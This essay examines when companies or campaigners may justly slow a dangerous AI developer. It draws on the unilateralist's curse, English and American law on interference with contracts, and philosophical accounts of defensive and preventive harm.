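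Under this approach, a person who wants to slow a developer would take the evidence to a regulator, a court or a legislature and accept its decision. That may not be enough if the institution is biased. National institutions can also recreate the problem among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a step only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never developed them. A vote among companies able to build a dangerous AI system would leave out everyone who had decided not to try, and would probably favour building it too much. The decision would also affect billions of people who had no vote. A company that intends to build the system whatever the result has a weak claim to take part.

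### Whether the curse condemns the developer or the one who interferes

Building a dangerous system is also something one company can do alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may determine the outcome. A developer that goes ahead when its equally informed peers hold back should suspect that it has underestimated the danger.

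The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants to stop that developer. Several rivals, suppliers and funders could slow it, and the one that thinks worst of it is the most likely to act. That judgment may be mistaken, and the developer's failure to consult anyone doesn't make it more accurate.

The principle of conformity still gives some guidance about which of the two is in the wrong. If most informed people think the project is too dangerous, an actor who slows the developer brings the outcome closer to what a vote would have produced. If most think the project is acceptable, the actor who slows it is the outlier.

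Building a system and sabotaging it can both be wrong. Most people might believe that a company should not build a certain system, but also that nobody should wreck its computers to prevent this. An actor therefore needs to expect most people to support the particular means as well as the aim. Whether the means are necessary and proportionate is a further moral question.

If everyone may either build a technology or block others from building it, nobody's decision is final. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a wasteful tug-of-war between people who disagree. AI companies in that position would spend money and attention on obstructing each other and defending themselves, leaving less of both for safety.

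The model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, which fits targeted slowing badly. A competitor that imposes a delay is more likely to set off a race than a regulator that imposes the same delay. So even if a rival is right that a developer ought to slow down, someone else may be better placed to slow it.

### When rivals judge each other

Rivals also lack the shared aim that the model assumes, and their errors are biased toward acting, because each gains if another is slowed. Suppose that slowing a certain company is worth −1 to the world, and that each of its five competitors overestimates that value by 1 on average. Each competitor then has a 50% chance of thinking the step is good. This bias raises the chance that at least one of them takes it from 58% to 97%.

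A vote would no longer solve the problem. A majority of the five competitors would approve the step half the time, compared with 3% of the time if they were unbiased. Averaging their estimates would do no better, because consulting others reduces random errors but not a bias they all share. Approval from five companies that would all benefit from a rival's delay is therefore weak evidence that the delay is a good idea, and approval from one informed company that would lose by it should count for much more.

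An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), treats bias as a separate problem from the curse, since a single biased agent may go badly wrong even when no one else is involved. Self-interest can also lead an agent to take a step it knows is bad for everyone else. Discounting one's estimate because other people could act does not correct for bias or self-interest.

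Observers who have nothing to gain may still make the same mistakes, because they read the same leaks and commentators. Shared errors weaken the curse. If half the variance in five agents' estimates comes from a shared error, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%. If the whole error is shared, the chance is 16%, the same as for one agent. But shared errors also make agreement less informative, so ten campaign groups that rely on the same leaked memo are not much more reliable than one.

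AI companies are likely to be biased about each other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes the current competition partly to people's tendency to see themselves as doing good and to believe what suits their interests. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) worked out what follows if two competing developers each believe they are the safer one.

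In Tan's model the first to deploy artificial general intelligence wins a prize worth V, after paying a cost I. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both developers suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. One developer believes that its own system would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival. If the winner takes the whole prize, the developer's gain from being first instead of second is

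π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the extra reason to win that a developer has if it thinks itself safer than its rival. The premium grows with D, so the developers that most fear a disaster may also be in the greatest hurry. Suppose two rivals each put their own chance of building a safe system at 90% and the other's at 80%. They cannot both be right, but each adds a tenth of D to the value it places on winning.

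Tan is concerned with developers that speed up because they believe they would handle AI more safely than somebody else. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as three leaders who have each defended building AI quickly on this ground, though at most one of them can be right about being the safest. The same belief can also justify interfering with a rival, since slowing the rival down would prevent its disaster just as well as outpacing it.

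Honest people with no commercial interest can also overestimate a rival's danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He at first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told other scientists. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat.

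A company can check itself for this kind of bias. Before it examines a rival, it can write down what evidence would show that a developer is too dangerous, and apply the same standard to its own record. It can leave the decision to people who own no shares in the company, or give up whatever it would gain from the rival's delay. Musk's kinder view of Anthropic, for example, would have been more credible from someone with no stake in the Memphis lease.

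### Whether people and institutions already correct for it

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse affects only people who fail to think the problem through. Its example is a group of scientists who must each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. If the others follow their first impressions, a scientist who favours publishing will realise that her decision matters only if all of them are against it, in which case publishing is probably a mistake. So she stays silent. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and no one can infer anything from the others' silence. Each scientist is then free to act on her first impression, and the reasoning starts again.

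The essay's solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. Suppose there are fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they all followed their impressions, a harmful paper would be published 99% of the time. If each scientist with a favourable impression instead published with a probability of about 15%, this would fall to about 43%. Perfect reasoning therefore helps a great deal but leaves a large risk. A majority vote would approve the harmful paper only about 2% of the time.

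In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments, including scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and games with members of the public. Participants usually acted alone too often. They tended to act whenever the evidence they had seen slightly favoured it, even if others might know more.

Baldava's computer simulation *Unilateralist* reproduces one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B, and each member gets a private hint that is between 51% and 100% reliable. The larger the group, the more reliable a hint for B should be before anyone acts on it. By Baldava's approximation of the data, people in a group of three required a hint to be about 76% reliable before choosing B, close to the ideal of 75%. In a group of forty, they required only about 77%,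 though the ideal was about 96%.

Auction experiments show a similar failure. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports results from Holt and Sherman's 1994 study, in which people bid for an item whose value the seller knew better than they did. When winning was a sign that the item was worth less than it seemed, bids averaged 3.78, compared with about 3 for fully rational bidders. When winning gave no information about the item's value, bids averaged 2.03, almost exactly the rational amount. People could calculate a good bid, but they did not account enough for what winning implied about the item's value.

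Some evidence points the other way. *Rational Unilateralists* cites a study of US federal auctions in which companies bid very sensibly. But companies that bid regularly find out what their purchases were worth and can learn from their mistakes. An actor may have to decide only once whether to cut off an AI developer, and may never learn whether the decision was right.

Lewis and colleagues also found that people's dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome works against the curse, because it sometimes leads them to refuse a step that seems good. When only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high, this reluctance makes them less likely to act too often. It might restrain the handful of companies able to cut off a frontier developer's chips. It would presumably do less to restrain someone who can act in secret, because nobody would know whom to blame.

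In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often keep the curse under control without anyone being especially rational. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, even though they may be too optimistic, because later trials are designed to catch that mistake. Similarly, society benefits when people start businesses, even though most new businesses fail.

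Methods of slowing a developer differ in whether someone else can stop a mistaken attempt. A person who files a lawsuit or a complaint starts a process in which a judge or an official can reject a bad case, as the judge did when xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets. The filing may cause some harm, but the filer's misjudgement does not settle the result. A supplier that refuses to sell chips makes the final decision itself, so it needs to be much surer of its reasons.

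Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, because institutions have had little chance to adapt to them. He says future AI belongs in all three groups. Few institutions have experience deciding which AI developer is too dangerous to continue, so someone who wants to slow a developer cannot assume that others will correct a mistake.

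### Whether acting alone has mostly done good

Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that the historical record supports acting without permission. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Societies already discourage dissent through punishment, loyalty and the fear of standing out, and Hornbein thinks a general principle of conformity would discourage it further. He would rather people argue about the specific harm an action might do.

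Bostrom and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They accept that the principle might have done harm if everyone had followed it in the past, though they suspect that people remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. Past societies may have been so conformist that the curse was a useful counterweight. The 2017 blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people may still conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues count against this, at least when many people can act.

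Hornbein's examples also offer little support for slowing an AI developer on one's own judgment. The curse concerns mistakes among people who want the same thing, while Tubman and Schindler opposed people whose aims they did not share at all. Hospitals could easily have tried handwashing and stopped if it failed, but cutting off a developer in the mistaken belief that it is careless could let a worse one take the lead, and the actor may be unable to reverse that.

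Whistleblowers are a harder case for the principle. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought nobody should leak them, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know what the papers revealed. The people who kept quiet may also have been protecting themselves or the government, in which case their silence was poor evidence about the public good.

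Bostrom and colleagues add in their 2013 version that the principle can strengthen groups that are already powerful. A criminal cartel lasts longer if each boss defers to the others, and the public may be better off if one of them breaks away. An AI company's employees could be in a similar position if they all know about a danger the company has hidden. An insider who wants to reveal it should take a colleague's doubts about the evidence seriously, but has less reason to defer to a majority whose jobs and shares depend on keeping the danger secret.

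## The line between competing and interfering

An actor who is right that a developer should slow down still has to choose a fair way of slowing it. Harming a rival is not unfair in itself, since companies do it whenever they win customers from each other. *Interference* means harming a rival by obstructing its work or its dealings with others, rather than by offering something better. In a 1707 case about ducks, English judges had to distinguish interference from competition.

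Keeble owned a decoy pond, which lured wild ducks so that he could catch and sell them. His neighbour Hickeringill fired guns to frighten them away. *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, one of several printed reports of the case, records Hickeringill's defence that he had stood on his own land and that nobody owns wild ducks. Chief Justice Holt still found for Keeble. He compared the pond to a school. Anyone may open a second school and draw pupils away from the first, but "he must not shoot guns at the scholars". Likewise, Hickeringill could have built a better decoy next door. The right to open a competing school was already old law. *Application of Antitrust Principles to Business Tort Claims* traces the rule that competition is not a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue) to the Schoolmaster's Case of 1410, in which two teachers lost a suit against a newcomer who had forced down their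 fees.

### Means, motive and benefit

Keeble could have lost as many ducks to a better decoy as to the guns, so the size of the loss does not explain the difference. One explanation is the means used, since a decoy attracts ducks and a gun scares them. A rule about means is fairly easy to apply because nobody has to guess what the competitor was thinking. But someone can use an ordinary method only to do harm. Quimbee's *Tuttle v. Buck* describes how Cassius Buck, a wealthy Minnesota banker, threatened to drive the barber Edward Tuttle out of town, set up a rival barber shop solely to take his customers, and pressed people to use it. Opening a barber shop is an innocent act, yet in 1909 the state's highest court allowed Tuttle to sue.

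People with ordinary commercial motives can also interfere, so Buck's motive may not be what made the difference. In the 1790s the master of the *Othello*, a British ship trading off West Africa, fired a cannon at a canoe to stop it reaching a rival ship. As the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, observed in *OBG Limited and others v. Allan and others* (2007), he may have had nothing against the other trader. He wanted the local trade for himself, as any competitor would, and he was still liable. Conversely, a shopkeeper who cuts prices out of pure spite may still benefit the neighbourhood.

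A third possibility is that competition benefits somebody besides the winner. A better decoy brings more ducks to market, whereas gunfire only reduces Keeble's catch. But some tactics benefit outsiders and still seem wrong. In one of the *OBG* disputes, *OK!* magazine had bought exclusive rights to photographs of a celebrity wedding, and its rival *Hello!* published pictures taken by an intruder. Readers of *Hello!* got pictures they wanted, but the judges decided by three to two that *Hello!* had breached a duty of confidence to *OK!*. Similarly, a thief who posted a developer's model online would help everyone who downloaded it.

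### Why losing to a competitor is usually no wrong

John Stuart Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. He thought people are better off overall if everyone can pursue their aims without being deterred by such disappointment, so the losers have no right to protection from it. Society should step in only when the winner has used "fraud or treachery, and force". Mill therefore defends competition by its general benefit but limits only the means. His limits rule out Hickeringill's guns, if frightening ducks counts as force, but not Buck's barber shop.

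In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of harm. In the first, an act harms a person if it sets back their interests. In the second, it must also violate their rights, and Feinberg thought only this kind of harm could justify a criminal law. A company that loses customers to a better product is harmed only in the first sense, because it had no right to keep them. *Response to Long and Barr's Comments* finds much the same distinction in Mill.

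Feinberg's account explains why a fairly beaten company has no complaint, but it doesn't identify which tactics violate a competitor's rights. A developer has no right to make a cloud company do business with it, yet it seems to have a complaint if a rival frightens the cloud company into refusing. In *Competition Wrongs*, Cornell (2020) treats such wrongs as unjustifiable harming. On this view, a competitor with no prior right to the business it lost can still be wronged if whoever caused the loss lacked a good enough reason. A safety-motivated actor would then have to show that safety was a good enough reason.

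Heath argues in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) that the usual justification for competition is its benefit to people other than the competitors, who often lose by competing. If every runner trains for five hours a day instead of three, they may finish in the same order as before, but with less free time. Society encourages such contests because spectators see better races. In a market, buyers get lower prices, which also show everyone how scarce goods are.

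Competitors may therefore harm each other only by methods consistent with those benefits. In 1994 associates of the figure skater Tonya Harding arranged an attack on her rival Nancy Kerrigan. Injuring Kerrigan did nothing to make the skating better to watch, as practising harder would have. A company may care only about profit, as long as its tactics serve the purpose of the market.

Heath thinks companies must do more than obey the law, because legislators cannot foresee every harmful tactic. In his view, they should not profit from buyers' ignorance, push their costs onto outsiders, search for loopholes, or break rules when they are unlikely to be caught. A rival's unfair tactics may excuse a company that uses them too, but they do not make its conduct right.

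Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that Heath's approach still permits serious harms, even in an ideal market. For example, a cheaper product might ruin a town that depends on a competitor's factory, and it would be little comfort to the residents that buyers elsewhere gained more than the town lost.

### When the competition itself is dangerous

Heath calls a competition unhealthy if its benefits to outsiders do not outweigh what the competitors lose. Some competitions also hurt outsiders. In Hungary in the 1990s, some paprika makers ground old lead paint into the spice to improve its colour, others copied them to keep up, and many people got lead poisoning. AI companies are doing something similar if they endanger the public by racing, though the public also gets useful products from them.

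A developer in such a race cannot justify skipping safety tests by saying that its rivals skip them too. Heath counts threats to safety among the harms that companies should not impose on others. Heath's permission to outdo rivals also depends on the good that this does for everyone else, so even releasing a better model may become objectionable. That is normally the clearest example of fair competition, but if each new model pushes other companies to release theirs too early, it could do more damage than an act of obstruction.

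If a contest no longer deserves its special exemption from everyday morality, everyday morality applies again, and it forbids obstructing the racers through lies, threats or sabotage. A runner who believes that steroids have ruined the sport can report the users, campaign for drug tests or refuse to race, but may not injure the other runners. Heath says companies should "take the high road" even if they lose by it, and should not oppose rules that correct market failures. This position favours rules that apply to every developer over action against a single one.

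The racers could also agree to hold back. Heath mentions the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British university runners have an understanding that nobody trains very hard. Companies have less freedom to do this, because competition law widely forbids them to agree not to compete.

Heath was writing about ordinary business, in which a company that behaves ethically risks losing money. The advice is harder to accept if the reckless winner might kill millions of people. But anyone who attacks the winner for that reason needs an argument about when it is right to harm someone to protect others, because they can't defend the attack as competition.

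### What English courts decided

English judges came to separate competition from interference mainly by the means used, with an exception for people who act together. In the Mogul Steamship case, decided in 1889 and upheld by the House of Lords in 1892, a group of shipowners set out to control the tea trade from certain Chinese ports. According to Casebriefs, they cut their rates until competitors could not profitably send ships. They gave a 5% rebate to customers who shipped only with them, and withdrew it for the whole year from any who used another shipper. The shipowners won because they had pursued their own trade without fraud, threats or violence. Lord Esher dissented because he thought that rates too low for the shipowners themselves to sustain had no trading purpose and could only be meant to obstruct competitors.

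In Allen v Flood (1898), a union official warned a shipyard that its ironworkers would walk out if it kept employing certain shipwrights, and the yard dismissed the shipwrights. The jury found that the official had acted maliciously, but the House of Lords decided in his favour because the yard was free to dismiss the men and he had used no unlawful means. In England, a bad motive does not make one person's otherwise lawful act unlawful.

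Three years later, in *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), the same court ruled against a group. Officers and members of a Belfast butchers' union wanted Henry Leathem, a butcher in nearby Lisburn, to employ only union men. Leathem offered to pay for his workers to join, but the union insisted on punishing them. It also pressured a regular customer to stop buying his meat. The jury found that the defendants had meant to injure Leathem rather than to advance their own interests. They were liable because they had combined to injure him.

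A group with a better reason won in *Crofter Hand Woven Harris Tweed Co Ltd v. Veitch* (1941). Two union officials had told dockers on the Scottish island of Lewis not to handle yarn for seven tweed producers. This could have destroyed the producers' businesses, but the officials' real purpose was to protect the livelihoods of union members. The Lord Chancellor admitted that it was hard to explain why the number of people acting should matter, since a single tyrant can do more harm than many weaker people together. Likewise, one large chip supplier could hurt an AI developer more than a dozen small ones acting together.

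Judges had blurred these rules together by 2007, when the House of Lords separated two of the wrongs again in *OBG*. The table also includes the wrong from *Quinn*.

| Wrong | What the defendant does | What the defendant must intend |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing breach of contract | Gets someone to break a contract with the claimant | The breach, knowing that it is one |
| Causing loss by unlawful means | Interferes with someone's freedom to deal with the claimant, in a way that person could sue over | Loss to the claimant |
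| Conspiracy to injure | Joins with others to cause the claimant loss, even by lawful acts | Mainly to harm the claimant, not to advance the group's legitimate interests |

For the first two, it is enough that the defendant intended the breach or the loss as a means to something else. Merely foreseeing the result does not count. Civil servants who went on strike for higher pay, for instance, did not intend the losses of an abattoir that could no longer get its export certificates. This defence would rarely help anyone who sets out to slow a specific rival, since they by definition intend the delay.

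An honest mistake about the contract can be a defence, but not for someone who deliberately avoids asking about it. In another of the *OBG* disputes, a financier helped two employees to take a property deal that they owed to their employer. He was not liable because he had asked about a conflict of interest and believed their false assurance that there was none.

Unlawful means must affect a third party's freedom to deal with the claimant. In *Secretary of State for Health and another v Servier Laboratories Ltd* (2021), English health authorities alleged that a drug company had deceived the European Patent Office, and that this deception kept cheaper copies of a medicine off the market and cost them more than £200 million. The UK Supreme Court assumed the allegation was true but still rejected this part of their claim, because the patent office had no dealings with them. But a person who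 disabled a cloud company's machines to cut off an AI developer would be liable to both the cloud company and the developer.

### What American courts decided

American courts give more weight to motive. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), Justice Elliott of the Minnesota Supreme Court wrote that a man is not competing if he opens a shop at a loss only to ruin a competitor and intends to close it afterwards. An AI company would be doing the same if it gave away a model at a loss solely to bankrupt a rival and then withdrew it.

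Elliott personally doubted that Tuttle had alleged enough, because nothing in the complaint showed that Buck ran the shop at a loss or planned to close it. Buck might simply have been a richer and more energetic competitor. The majority disagreed. As Elliott's doubt shows, a rule about motive is hard to apply because a vindictive competitor and an ambitious one often do the same things. The court later made clear, in *Sorenson v. Chevrolet Motor Co* (1927), that a person may tell the trade not to buy from a competitor, provided they do so without threats, lies or harassment.

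Many courts now start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow but don't have to. Under section 766, a person who intentionally and improperly causes someone to break a contract is liable for the money the other party loses as a result. Section 766B gives similar protection to business that a company reasonably expects but has not yet secured by contract.

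Whether the interference was improper is usually the hardest part. Section 767 gives seven factors, which the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Mason v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (1998) sets out:

- the nature of the conduct
- the actor's motive
- the interests of the person harmed
- the interests the actor wanted to advance
- society's interest in protecting both the actor's freedom and the other's contracts
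- how directly the conduct caused the interference
- the relations between the parties

The list assigns no weights to the seven factors, so two judges could agree on all of them and still reach opposite results. Watkins (2012), in a study of Arkansas law, called the factors ambiguous and unnecessary.

Massachusetts has a simpler test, under which a defendant is liable only if they had an improper motive or used improper means. Open Casebook's *Interference with Contract or Economic Opportunity* reprints the 1990 decision that adopted it. Geltman, a consultant, advised companies that leased trucks. One of his clients abandoned its contract with a leasing company, which lost $60,000 and sued Geltman. He won because he had told no lies, made no threats, and wanted to earn money rather than hurt the leasing company. In England he might well have lost, since knowingly inducing the breach would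 have been enough to make him liable.

Other states have also narrowed the tort. The California Supreme Court decided in 1995 that a company suing over lost future business must prove some wrong beyond the interference itself. In *Carvel Corp. v Noonan* (2004), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that an ice-cream company was not liable for drawing customers away from its own franchised shops. This was because its conduct was not a crime or separate tort, was not aimed solely at harming the shops, and was not outrageous enough to create liability on its own.

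Section 768 adds a privilege for competitors. A company may take business from a rival if the two compete for that business and the company uses no wrongful means, does not unlawfully restrain trade, and acts at least partly to advance its own competitive interests. According to *Application of Antitrust Principles to Business Tort Claims*, the privilege generally covers expected business and contracts that either side can end at will, but not other existing contracts.

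Oddly, the last of these conditions denies the privilege to actors motivated only by safety. A developer that wants a rival's customers can use the privilege, but a charity that wants only to prevent a disaster cannot, because it isn't competing. Nor can a developer that acts purely for safety. Such actors are not automatically liable, since the court must still find their conduct improper, but they have to rely on a vaguer rule.

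### Whether a good cause excuses interference

In England an individual who harms a rival using only lawful means does not need an excuse. Someone who induces a breach of contract does, and good intentions are usually not enough. In 1905 the House of Lords considered a miners' union that had called its members out of work to keep the price of coal high. The union said the mine owners would gain too, but the Lords held it liable because it had meant the miners to break their contracts.

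The law sometimes allows one person to persuade another to break a contract. In *Crofter* the Lord Chancellor said that a father may persuade his daughter to break off her engagement to a scoundrel, because he has a moral duty to do so. (A broken engagement was then a breach of contract.) In *Brimelow v Casson* (1924), an English judge similarly found that a group of performers' associations was justified in persuading theatres to break their contracts with a manager who paid chorus girls so little that some turned to prostitution.

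Someone who persuaded a chip supplier to stop selling to a reckless developer could cite that case, and the possible harm would be far greater. But the chorus girls were already suffering, nobody seriously disputed the cause, and closing theatres to the manager put direct pressure on him to pay more. Harm from a future AI model is a prediction that informed people dispute, and another developer might build a similar model anyway. A judge would probably also ask why the actor had not gone to a regulator first. Mill thought that a private person may stop someone who is evidently preparing to commit a crime, but training a powerful model is not generally a crime.

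A group accused of conspiracy can defend itself somewhat more easily in England, because it can argue that its real purpose was to prevent a disaster and that the developer's loss was only a means. *Crofter* supports this kind of argument, though the union officials in that case were protecting their own members' wages. Rivals who made it would have to persuade the court that safety, or at least their own trade, mattered more to them than injuring the developer.

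In the United States, motive and the interests of society are factors in section 767 of the Restatement, so a sincere concern for the public can help a defendant whose means were acceptable. The Massachusetts judges quoted a Utah court's warning that a broader tort would outlaw ordinary persuasion, such as urging people not to eat certain foods or deal with certain companies. Under section 772, giving someone truthful information is not improper even if it leads them to break a contract. But a good motive does not excuse improper means. In Massachusetts, either an improper motive or improper means is enough, so a person who lied to protect the public would still have acted improperly.

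### Four ways to slow an AI developer

**Publishing a better model** is lawful and normally fair, even if the publisher hopes that a rival will run out of money. Customers get something useful that they are free to ignore. An American court might object if the publisher's only purpose was to ruin the rival, as Tuttle alleged of Buck, but it would not object if the publisher was also trying to win customers. The stronger moral objection, which follows from Heath's argument, is that the new model may speed up a dangerous race.

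**Outbidding a rival for an engineer** is usually fair as well. She gains from the offer, and if she gives the notice her contract requires, the new employer hasn't induced a breach. Persuading her to leave before a fixed term ends, or to bring confidential files, would be different, as would predatory hiring, in which a company hires a rival's staff to keep them from the rival rather than to use their work.

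**Persuading a supplier to break a contract** is interference, even if the persuader asks politely. In England the persuader is liable if it knew the supplier would be breaking the contract, unless it can show a justification as strong as the one in Brimelow v Casson. In the United States the competitor's privilege would not cover a fixed-term contract, and liability would depend on the persuader's methods and motives. Persuading a supplier to break a contract is also harder to defend morally than persuading it not to sign one, because the developer has made plans that depend on the supplier's promise.

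Whether there is a breach can depend on timing. If a campaigner persuaded SpaceX to end Anthropic's Memphis lease with proper notice, once the contract allows it, SpaceX would only be using a right it already had, and Anthropic would have time to find other machines. Persuading SpaceX to switch the machines off overnight would deprive Anthropic of time that the contract guarantees.

**Spreading a false safety claim** fails nearly every standard. Suppose a company invents a test result showing that a rival's model helps people make biological weapons. That is fraud in Mill's sense. It also exploits buyers' ignorance, which Heath forbids, and American law treats it as an improper means, apart from any question of defamation. Even if the company sincerely believes the rival is dangerous for some other reason, customers and regulators would be acting on false information. They would also have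 less reason to believe the next warning, which might be real. A company that reports an honest test and later finds an error has not lied, though it should correct the report as publicly as it made it. An accurate result could drive away just as many of the rival's customers, but they would leave because of something true about the product.

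## Whether a dangerous developer may be harmed to protect others

Someone who grabs a drunk driver's keys is not competing with the driver, so rules about fair competition cannot tell us whether it was right. People who want to slow a dangerous AI developer can defend themselves in a similar way, by saying that they are protecting others from it. Spelled out, their argument has five premises:

1. The developer imposes a grave risk on people who have not consented to it.
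2. The developer is responsible for that risk and has no adequate justification for it.
3. Anyone responsible for an unjust threat is morally liable to proportionate harm that prevents it.
4. Slowing the developer would help to prevent the threat.
5. No milder means would do.

If all five are true, slowing the developer does not wrong it. Whether slowing it would help depends mostly on who would take its place.

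In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005) uses *moral liability* to mean that a person has acted in a way that makes it no wrong to them to inflict a particular harm. Liability differs from desert, which gives a reason to inflict a harm even when it protects nobody. Defensive liability only permits a harm that helps to prevent a threat, so the argument does not support slowing a company to punish it for past recklessness.

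It can sometimes be right to harm an innocent person too. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), an engineer turns a runaway trolley away from five people, and it kills a workman on another track. The engineer has a *lesser-evil justification*. The workman has done nothing to lose his right to life, so the good has to be much greater than the harm, and many people think that he or his family has a claim to compensation. An attacker has no such claim. How much good must come from harming a dangerous developer, and whether compensation is owed, therefore depend largely on whether the developer is more like the attacker or the workman.

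Nearly all of this literature is about killing. A company that is slowed usually loses only time and money, so a danger too uncertain to justify killing anyone might still justify a milder action, such as ending the company's lease.

### Whether a risk is a threat

A developer might object that it threatens nobody, because its next system will probably be harmless. McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, imagines someone who is considering committing a murder, which raises the victim's risk of being killed from almost nothing to 10%. If the potential murderer can only be stopped now, McMahan sees no reason why an innocent person should bear that risk to spare the one who created it. A 1% chance that an AI system will kill everybody is smaller, but it falls on billions of people, and a delay might be enough to prevent it.

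People impose small risks on each other all the time. One of McMahan's examples is a careful driver whose car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks that she is liable to defensive harm, because she chose an activity that she knew was slightly dangerous to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Quong disagrees, arguing that careful driving benefits people so much overall that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. A developer could say the same about careful AI research. But Quong's argument works only if the practice as a whole is worth its risks, and people dispute whether frontier AI development is.

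Even on McMahan's view, the driver is liable only because her car actually goes out of control. Most writers on this subject ask what people may do given all the facts, including facts they cannot know. If a developer's system would have turned out harmless, the developer was not liable, however reasonable the fear. In another of McMahan's examples, a murderer's innocent twin knocks on a door to ask for help, and the frightened resident attacks him with a knife. The resident is not to blame for her mistake, but she is still the one threatening an innocent person. An actor who slowed a harmless developer could also be in the wrong without being to blame, and would presumably owe it compensation.

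It is easier to show that the developer is responsible for whatever risk there is. McMahan excuses a man who makes a call without knowing that his phone will set off a bomb, because he could not have foreseen the explosion. Anthropic has warned its investors of existential risks, so it could hardly use this excuse, and its competitors have heard the same warnings.

A developer also cannot excuse itself by saying that someone else would build the system anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a villain who holds his victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference, but the victim may still harm one of them if that is the only way to escape. This condition matters because harming one helper achieves nothing if the others will go on filling the bath regardless.

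### Prevention and pre-emption

A developer that is still training a dangerous system has not yet hurt anyone with it. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan distinguishes defence against an attack in progress from *pre-emptive* defence against an imminent attack and *preventive* defence against a more distant threat. Stopping a dangerous system from being released tomorrow would be pre-emptive. Most targeted slowing is preventive, because it takes away chips, staff or money that the developer needs for later systems.

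The law generally forbids both states and individuals from using preventive defence. McMahan thinks imminence matters morally mainly as evidence that an attack will happen, since someone who plans to attack next year has more time to change their mind than someone already raising a knife. But a distant attack can be more certain than a near one. In McMahan's Paralysis Case, an illness will leave you helpless in about a week, and an old enemy has written a detailed plan to kill you then. You go to the police, but he convinces them that you are delusional. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if that is the only way to survive.

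But a confident prediction does not by itself make someone liable to harm. McMahan contrasts this enemy with a five-year-old whose genes give him a greater than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. It might be permissible to confine the boy, as in a quarantine, but this would wrong him because he has done nothing to make himself liable. Society would owe him as happy a life as it could arrange.

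An AI developer falls between the enemy and the child. It has raised money, bought computers and announced what it wants to build, but it does not intend to kill anybody. A closer parallel may be soldiers in peacetime whose government is secretly planning an unjust war. McMahan argues that these soldiers can be liable to preventive attack if they chose to join the army when they could have foreseen where this might lead, and if they would obey an order to fight.

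By analogy, a developer could be liable now if it chose to work towards dangerous systems and would in fact continue once they became too dangerous. The choice is easy to prove, but it is harder to show what the developer would do later. A developer that really would stop in time is not liable, even if others have good reason to think it wouldn't. The best evidence is probably what the developer did in the past when stopping was expensive.

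Other philosophers give imminence more weight. Suzanne Uniacke argues in *On Getting One's Retaliation in First* (2007) that pre-emption is not self-defence. Uwe Steinhoff, in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, would reserve the term "self-defence" for force against people who are attacking or about to attack, and judge force against other dangerous people by different criteria. Yaffe argues in *Prevention and Imminence* (2011) that the case for harming someone to prevent wrongdoing is often much weaker if the wrongdoing is not imminent. Steinhoff and Yaffe still leave some room for preventive harm, but an actor could not justify it simply by citing what people may do when someone is attacking them.

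Michael Walzer, a leading writer on just wars, opposed preventive war but allowed a state to strike before an attack was imminent. The enemy had to have shown a clear intention to injure the state and be actively preparing to do so, and waiting had to greatly increase the danger. Requiring an intention to injure would protect every well-meaning AI developer from harm, which seems too generous because a reckless developer can kill as many people as a malicious one.

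Waiting can remove the last chance to act. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor shortly before it was due to start up. After that, bombing it would have released radioactive material. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case for the raid, although it was illegal. A developer about to publish a dangerous model's weights creates a similar deadline, since nobody can recall them afterwards. But governments also misjudge such threats. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly in the name of self-defence, over weapons that did not exist.

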